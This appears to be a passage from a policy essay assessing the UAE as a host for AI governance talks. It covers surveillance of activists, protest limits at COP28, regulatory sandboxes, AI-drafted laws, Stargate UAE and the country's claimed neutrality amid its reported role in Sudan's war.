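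Pegasus is spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator access to the contents of a phone. In 2016 Mansoor received text messages with a suspicious link and passed them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which traced the link to Pegasus. The attempt is well documented, but the attacker's identity is inferred, though on good grounds. In *Protests at COP28 restricted by ‘shocking level of censorship’* (Gambrell, 2023), the Associated Press says only that the UAE government "likely" deployed the spyware. Human Rights Watch goes further and says that Mansoor's 2018 conviction rested on material from his phone after a Pegasus infection. The 2016 attack failed because he didn't open the link, so Human Rights Watch must mean a different attack, for which it gives no technical evidence. NSO Group denies knowing how its customers use Pegasus or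 being responsible for that use.

The firmest finding on Pegasus spyware comes from a family case in London. In 2021 the High Court published its finding that agents of Sheikh Mohammed, Dubai or the UAE had hacked the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers, with his express or implied authority. Sheikh Mohammed, who rules Dubai, where the summit is held, denied it. The judge weighed expert evidence and applied the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities.

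Delegates also have fewer safe ways to talk. In 2023, according to Human Rights Watch, the UAE banned the encrypted app Signal and restricted calls on WhatsApp. According to researchers whom The New York Times consulted in 2019, ToTok, a local alternative, gave the security forces access to messages. The company denied this.

### What COP28 allowed

In March 2023 the organizers of a climate and health conference in Abu Dhabi told speakers not to "criticize Islam, the government, corporations or individuals" and not to protest. The Financial Times uncovered the warning, and Human Rights Watch then drew attention to it. As far as is known, the warning did not come from the government. The organizers may have been protecting their guests, but such warnings limit discussion without any official stepping in.

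A UAE spokesperson, asked whether COP28 would allow criticism, promised "safe spaces where all voices may be heard". In August the conference's Emirati president, Sultan Al Jaber, and the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, jointly promised in UN Climate Change's *On an Inclusive COP28* (2023) that activists would have room to "assemble peacefully and make their voices heard", in line with international human rights norms.

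Activists could protest at the Dubai climate summit, but only inside the UN-run Blue Zone, where the biggest demonstration had about 500 people, as Gambrell reports. Climate summits usually draw marches of tens of thousands through the host city. Marchers in Dubai called for a ceasefire in Gaza but could not name the states involved. On 9 December a much smaller group demanded the release of Mansoor, another Emirati prisoner and the Egyptian activist Alaa Abdel-Fattah. They could show the men's pictures but not their names, and about ten minutes before the start the UN made them fold over their signs, saying that it could not otherwise guarantee the protest's security.

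The UAE's COP28 team said that the UN "exclusively" reviewed applications for protests in the zone. That is a fair point. The ban on naming states was one of the UN's own rules, and Context's *Climate activists say U.N. restricting protest at COP28* (2023) reports that activists also blamed the UN. But Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, thought the setting largely determined how the UN interpreted those rules, and said there had perhaps been fewer obstacles in earlier years, according to Al-Monitor's *UAE repressive environment complicating COP28 activism* (2023). The late order about the prisoners' names supports her, since it is difficult to see what security problem the names would have caused in most other countries. The restrictions were not complete, since Callamard gave an interview at the conference in a T-shirt with Mansoor's picture on it, according to the American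 broadcaster WPR.

### What a host-country agreement protects

When a UN body meets away from its headquarters, it signs a host-country agreement with the host government. Amnesty International's *UNFCCC COP28 Host Country Agreement* (2024) reproduces the one for COP28. The agreement gave registered participants a right to free entry visas, and the UAE could refuse a person only on specific criminal or security grounds, not for their politics or profession. Participants had immunity for what they said and did in connection with the meeting. The UN controlled the premises, and the agreement included a promise to respect privacy.

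The agreement's protection had gaps, because one clause obliged participants to respect UAE law and not to interfere in the country's internal affairs, and another allowed immunity to be waived if it would "impede the course of justice". Atoll Times' *Activists stage rare UAE politics protest during COP28 climate summit* (2023), a Reuters report, states that local laws did not apply in the Blue Zone. Based on the agreement's text, Amnesty International finds this unclear and worries that the UAE could have punished people for their words once they left the zone. Privacy was the only human right the agreement mentioned, despite the public assurance that Al Jaber and Stiell gave after signing it. Few participants could have known these terms, because Amnesty International obtained the text only in June 2024, six months after the conference.

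The entry rule did not always work either. The UAE refused a visa to James Lynch, a director of the human rights group FairSquare, although the UN had confirmed his place. An official later told a journalist that nothing prevented Lynch from entering, and Lynch decided to travel after all.

The UN's Internet Governance Forum is a closer comparison for AI policy. It met in Riyadh in December 2024, although Saudi courts had imposed long prison terms for social media posts. Rights groups used the occasion to call for the prisoners' release. The forum is open to anyone who registers, so critics of the Saudi government could attend without its invitation, and they could speak online without entering the country.

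The World Governments Summit has no outside body like the UN to negotiate terms or confirm a place for someone the host would rather refuse. Presidents and foreign ministers have immunity under international law wherever they travel, but an academic or a journalist at the summit has only the protection of ordinary UAE law. The 2028 AI Summit would have the same weakness, because that series has no secretariat either. The UAE could still publish its own guarantees on entry, speech and data. These would be weaker than an agreement with the UN because the government could withdraw them, but it accepted most of the same guarantees for COP28.

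### Al Olama's speech and the case for a limited debate

Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, told the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 that tyrannical AI can be avoided. *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026) reports that he wanted governments to prioritize access to technology and infrastructure.

Wider access is a serious answer to the danger that a few companies or countries will control AI, but it does not protect people from government surveillance. His audience in Geneva was also quite different from the one in Dubai. About 4,000 people from more than 170 countries attended, including civil society groups, according to *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a page by the German political foundation FES.

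There is a reasonable case that a limited debate in the UAE is better than none. The protest for Mansoor, which Human Rights Watch joined and called historic, would not have happened without COP28. Much of AI policy can also go ahead without anyone criticizing the host. For example, delegates from poorer countries could make their complaints at the 2024 roundtable in Dubai.

Lynch, by contrast, argues in FairSquare's *Gulf repression under spotlight as UN Human Rights Council meets* that the UAE answered the attention of COP28 with a new mass trial. The timing is striking, since the first hearing was on 7 December 2023, two days before the protest, but it doesn't show that the conference caused the trial. Several defendants were near or past the end of their sentences, and a wish to keep them in prison would explain the new charges at least as well. Still, COP28 did not stop the trial, and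 a few hours of permitted protest brought the prisoners no visible benefit.

The larger problem for AI governance is that fear limits debate on only some subjects. Delegates in Dubai can argue freely about open-source models or productivity, but they are much less free to discuss police cameras, spyware or the censorship of true information. People who live in the UAE on residence permits risk the most if they do.

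## The UAE as a testing ground for AI rules and as a neutral host

Speaking by video at the World Governments Summit on 13 February 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told Al Olama that the UAE could be the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI, where people would try out the technology and see what went wrong. *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI* (Newman, 2024) quotes his reason: "It's very hard to get all the regulatory ideas right in a vacuum."

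Altman also wanted a global watchdog that could decide which audits and safety measures a superintelligent system needs before its release. *AI poised to change world 'like mobile phones did'* (Combs, 2024) reports that he thought the UAE was "well-positioned" to lead the talks on this "for a bunch of reasons", but neither report lists them.

Two days later, Al Olama backed the sandbox idea in a Bloomberg interview and promised to push for it. The World Governments Summit reposted the interview as *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground*.

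At the time, Altman was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a project to make AI chips. Al Olama joked about this on stage, saying he was looking to raise $7 trillion himself. Trying rules out on a small scale is still sensible, but Altman was not a very good judge of whether a Gulf state should lead talks on regulating his company while he was trying to raise money in the region.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

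A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, limited trial in which a company uses a new product under special rules so that regulators can learn from it. The first was a British scheme for financial technology in 2016, according to Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The regulator that ran it, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), described its first year in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). A trial went like this:

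1. A firm applied and had to show that its product was genuinely new, would benefit consumers and needed a live test. The FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants.
2. The FCA set limits. Most start-ups got a restricted licence that capped the volume of business they could do during the test.
3. A case officer supervised the test and added safeguards. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies, for example, had to guarantee full refunds if the money was lost.
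4. Every firm needed an exit plan, so that it could stop at any point with as little harm as possible to its customers.
5. The firm wrote a final report, and the FCA published general lessons. These included some failures, such as the nine accepted firms that never managed to run a test.

The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to AI. Article 57, in the EU AI Act's *Chapter VI*, requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, with a written plan, a time limit and an authority that looks for risks to fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 58* also requires the entry criteria to be transparent and fair.

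Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests of high-risk AI outside a sandbox, and they are more specific about the people affected. The EU AI Act's *Article 61* normally requires companies to get these people's informed consent and lets anyone withdraw without giving a reason. A test can last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the system's decisions must be reversible, according to Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 60*.

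The European rules also have gaps. Police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, though the test must not harm the people involved. The final report on a sandbox trial becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*. The EU is also late in setting up sandboxes. Only Spain had a working AI sandbox in August 2025, and the deadline for the others has since moved back a year to 2 August 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

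Altman's proposal was much looser than either model. He spoke of a "contained way" to "give people the future and let them experiment with it". In his reported remarks, he didn't say who would choose the products, how many people they would reach or who could stop the trial. Marcelin warns that AI companies may look for the least strict sandbox in Europe. A country that offers itself as the world's sandbox could also attract companies looking for less strict rules.

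### Laws drafted with AI as a test case

A trial in the UAE would be most useful to other countries if the people affected had agreed to it, an independent body supervised it, anyone could report failures, and its lessons applied elsewhere. The government's plan to draft laws with AI is a good case to check against these conditions, because it is a real experiment in how a state uses the technology.

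On 14 April 2025, Sheikh Mohammed announced a plan to use AI to help write laws. A new cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, would build a database that links the country's laws to court judgments and public services and tracks the laws' effect on society. According to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), the AI would then suggest changes. The government expected to make laws up to 70% faster. In the Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025), AI researchers said that the plan went further than anything elsewhere but that details were scant.

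Governments elsewhere had already used AI in lawmaking. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance on water meters in 2023 that ChatGPT had written, and Ohio began using AI to revise its administrative code in 2020. Both examples come from *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security.

Voters in a democracy consent to laws only indirectly, through the legislature they elect, but people in the UAE cannot do even that. The government has promised online platforms where the public can comment on legislation, which Schneier on Security considers the most intriguing part of the plan. These platforms could help, but the country's speech laws would make frank comments risky.

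The published plan shows no independent supervisor for the trial. A unit of the cabinet would be judging the cabinet's own system, whereas the FCA was judging other people's products. AI makes it easy to write special provisions for thousands of separate cases, and the people in charge could hide favours among them, so somebody outside the government would need to look for these.

It would also be hard to learn about failures. At the 2026 summit, Mohammed Bin Taliah, the UAE's chief of government services, told Euronews that AI had cut the time for some services from about a working week to less than ten minutes, and he praised facial recognition at the airports (Gregory, 2026, *UAE harnesses AI to slash bureaucracy and speed up public services*). The interview includes no error rates or figures for people wrongly refused by a system. Officials in every country boast about their successes,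 but in most democracies newspapers and angry applicants can safely publicize the failures.

Some lessons would apply in other countries, such as whether the AI overlooks contradictions between statutes or mistranslates clauses from Arabic into English. Al Olama argues that the UAE's diversity makes it a good testing ground, and his argument is reasonable for technical questions. A face scanner that works on Dubai's residents works on people from many countries. The 70% target is much less useful abroad, since drafting is rarely the slow part of making a law. Legislators spend more time reaching agreement, and in the UAE fewer people have to agree.

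The UAE could probably run good trials of whether an AI system works, but it is a poor place to test whether the rules for one protect people from their government.

### Stargate UAE

Altman's international sandbox does not seem to have been set up, but OpenAI has entered a very large business partnership in the UAE. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that it is developing with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The cluster is due to draw one gigawatt of power, with the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In return, the UAE would invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

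The cluster is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which the presidents of both countries unveiled, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser, controls G42, which leads the project.

The war with Iran has since complicated the plan. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces threatened the site in a video. The UAE now expects to spread the later phases around the country and put some buildings underground. Reuters reported this, citing anonymous sources, in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

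OpenAI presents such projects as a way to spread "democratic AI". OpenAI (2025) defined this as AI that protects democratic principles, including people's freedom to choose how they use it and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". The company wants to give countries an alternative to authoritarian versions of AI. According to Fortune (2025), its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the programme helps countries determine their own future when few can afford to build a rival.

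The UAE is a strange first partner by OpenAI's own definition. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made the basic objection in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*: "You can't conflate governments and humans." She argued that a company supplying AI to a government that doesn't protect free expression is helping that government consolidate control. The claim to be displacing authoritarian technology is also doubtful. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations expects the Chinese AI already in the UAE's surveillance systems to remain there for years, according to MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism*.

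The objection became more concrete in February 2026. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government, tuned to the local dialect and possibly with limits on content. One anonymous source who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line, but the details weren't settled.

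On the same day, OpenAI published its rules for local versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). No deployment may enable mass surveillance or persecution. Local versions may change the tone but not the balance of facts, and ChatGPT must tell users when the law has forced it to leave something out.

These are better commitments than most technology companies have made about censorship. But the promises about facts and omissions apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and the UAE version is for the government. OpenAI's "red-line principles" cover both. They rule out severe harms, manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, and they include a commitment to privacy. OpenAI does not explain how an outsider could check whether a security agency in Abu Dhabi is following them.

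### Whether a state with a stake can test the rules

The UAE has a large financial stake in AI. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sees a chance for the country to export intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). Microsoft agreed in 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42 (CSIS, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*). MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. A year later, OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi, while funds in the region were reportedly in talks to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

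If a trial in the UAE showed that an OpenAI product was dangerous, the state would be publishing bad news about its own investment.

Other countries also have a financial stake in AI. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and its government helped arrange Stargate UAE. Britain hosted the first AI Summit and later welcomed its own data-centre partnership, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025). France hosted the Paris summit while promoting Mistral, its national AI company. If a financial stake disqualified a country from testing AI rules, hardly any country with enough expertise would be left.

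The better objection to the UAE is that the same few people have a stake in the AI industry and the power to regulate it. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs the main AI company, runs the largest sovereign wealth fund and advises on national security, and his brother is president. Ministers in London or Paris may also want a company to succeed, but courts, opposition parties and regulators can obstruct them. Those checks often work badly, and the American ones have not stopped Washington from promoting its own companies abroad, but almost nobody in the UAE is in a position to obstruct its leaders.

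A company could partly address this by inviting foreign auditors and promising in advance to publish their findings. That would make a UAE trial far more credible, at least as a test for technical faults.

### The claim that the UAE "does not choose sides"

Al Olama argues for the UAE as a host on diplomatic grounds. At the 2026 summit he told Euronews that the world needs a place where even adversaries can talk, and that the UAE can offer one because it "does not choose sides". He said the summit gives every point of view a hearing, and added that "we don't preach". Bin Taliah called it a "neutral platform".

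There is good evidence for part of this. American, Russian and Ukrainian officials met in Abu Dhabi in early 2026 for talks on the war in Ukraine, and the UAE has helped to arrange prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, which few countries could have done. The summit also brings together people from rival technology industries. In 2026 Joseph Tsai, chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, spoke there about open-source AI, and the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the Chinese open models "just superb", according to Arab News' *As world fractures, experts weigh in on the politics of AI* (2026).

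In AI, though, the UAE has largely sided with the United States. When Al Olama endorsed Altman's idea in 2024, he called the UAE a "very strong partner" of the United States but refused to rule out Chinese companies. G42 had just said it would scale back in China to satisfy Washington. The Straits Times reports that the UAE later agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. Hatem Dowidar, the head of the telecoms group e&, complained about this sort of pressure at the 2026 summit: "if you use this technology, you cannot use the other".

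A country can choose a supplier and still be a useful host. China came to the summit at Bletchley Park even though Britain is a close American ally, and the 2028 AI Summit wouldn't need a neutral host any more than the earlier ones did. But Al Olama claims more neutrality for the UAE than Britain claimed for itself, and China has reason to doubt that the UAE would be even-handed in talks about, for example, export controls on chips. Iran has more reason to doubt it because the UAE hosts American troops, although the UAE can hardly be blamed for Iran's missiles.

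The most serious evidence against the claim that the UAE is a neutral host comes from Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, are fighting the army. UN investigators have documented war crimes and crimes against humanity by the RSF, and found that its atrocities during the capture of the city of El Fasher bore "hallmarks of genocide". In September 2026 the investigators concluded that people and companies operating from the UAE, or linked to it, had played a significant role in networks that recruited, paid and transported foreign fighters for the RSF, according to JURIST's *HRW urges Germany to confront UAE over role in Sudan atrocities* (2026).

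Human Rights Watch had reported in May that an Abu Dhabi security company hired hundreds of Colombians who went to fight alongside the RSF. It verified videos showing such contractors in El Fasher in October 2025, when the RSF took the city.

The UAE denies giving the RSF military support and says its aid is humanitarian. Sudan took the UAE to the International Court of Justice, which removed the case from its list in May 2025 because the UAE's reservation to the Genocide Convention left the court without jurisdiction. The court did not rule on whether Sudan's allegations were true.

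The UN finding, as JURIST summarizes it, concerns people and companies and includes no direct statement that the government gave the orders. On the government's role, Human Rights Watch infers that a state as centralized as the UAE would probably know if foreign fighters were training on its military bases. This is reasonable, and it makes the denial hard to believe.

If the findings are right, the UAE has taken a side in Sudan's war, one of the worst in the world. This is a criticism of the state rather than of the World Governments Summit, and it doesn't undo the talks on Ukraine. The UAE can mediate between Russia and Ukraine because it has good relations with both and they trust it enough to attend, which doesn't require it to be neutral in general. Sudan's government would not have that trust, and the UAE's part in the war would make Dubai an awkward place to discuss AI in warfare.

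### Why people attend, and what it achieves

Participants have ordinary reasons for going. International bodies can meet many ministers in one place. The International Monetary Fund and the Arab Monetary Fund, for instance, have for years held a forum for Arab finance ministers alongside the summit. AI companies go to find customers and capital. In 2024, Nvidia's Huang urged countries to build their own AI infrastructure, which would normally mean buying Nvidia's chips. Researchers get access to officials who may act on their advice, as The Future Society did when it ran the 2018 AI forum.

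None of these reasons depends on the visit improving the UAE's conduct. Some defenders of attendance also argue that engagement achieves more than staying away. This is hard to test, because nobody knows what the UAE would have done otherwise. Boycotts have not achieved much either. The European Parliament asked states to avoid Expo 2020, but Mansoor is still in prison.

The engagement argument is stronger for AI than for a world fair. If OpenAI left, the UAE could run Chinese open models on its own computers and would then have no supplier with published limits on surveillance. Tsai pointed out at the summit that open models appeal to governments because they let governments keep ownership and control.

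However, the best example of outside pressure working on the UAE is the American demand about China. The United States had chips that the UAE badly wanted, and the UAE accepted its condition for supplying them. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE contains no comparable condition about prisoners, police cameras or independent audits. The United States and its companies had more influence over the UAE than any conference guest has, but they seem to have used it for other purposes.

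Before the UAE's president visited Berlin in September 2026, Human Rights Watch asked Germany's leaders to challenge him publicly over Sudan and repression at home. Its Germany director called the government's silence "a free pass for future abuses", though the group doesn't ask governments to break off contact. A minister or chief executive could raise similar issues publicly in Dubai at little personal risk. An AI company could go further and make its next data centre depend on an outside audit of how the government uses its models.
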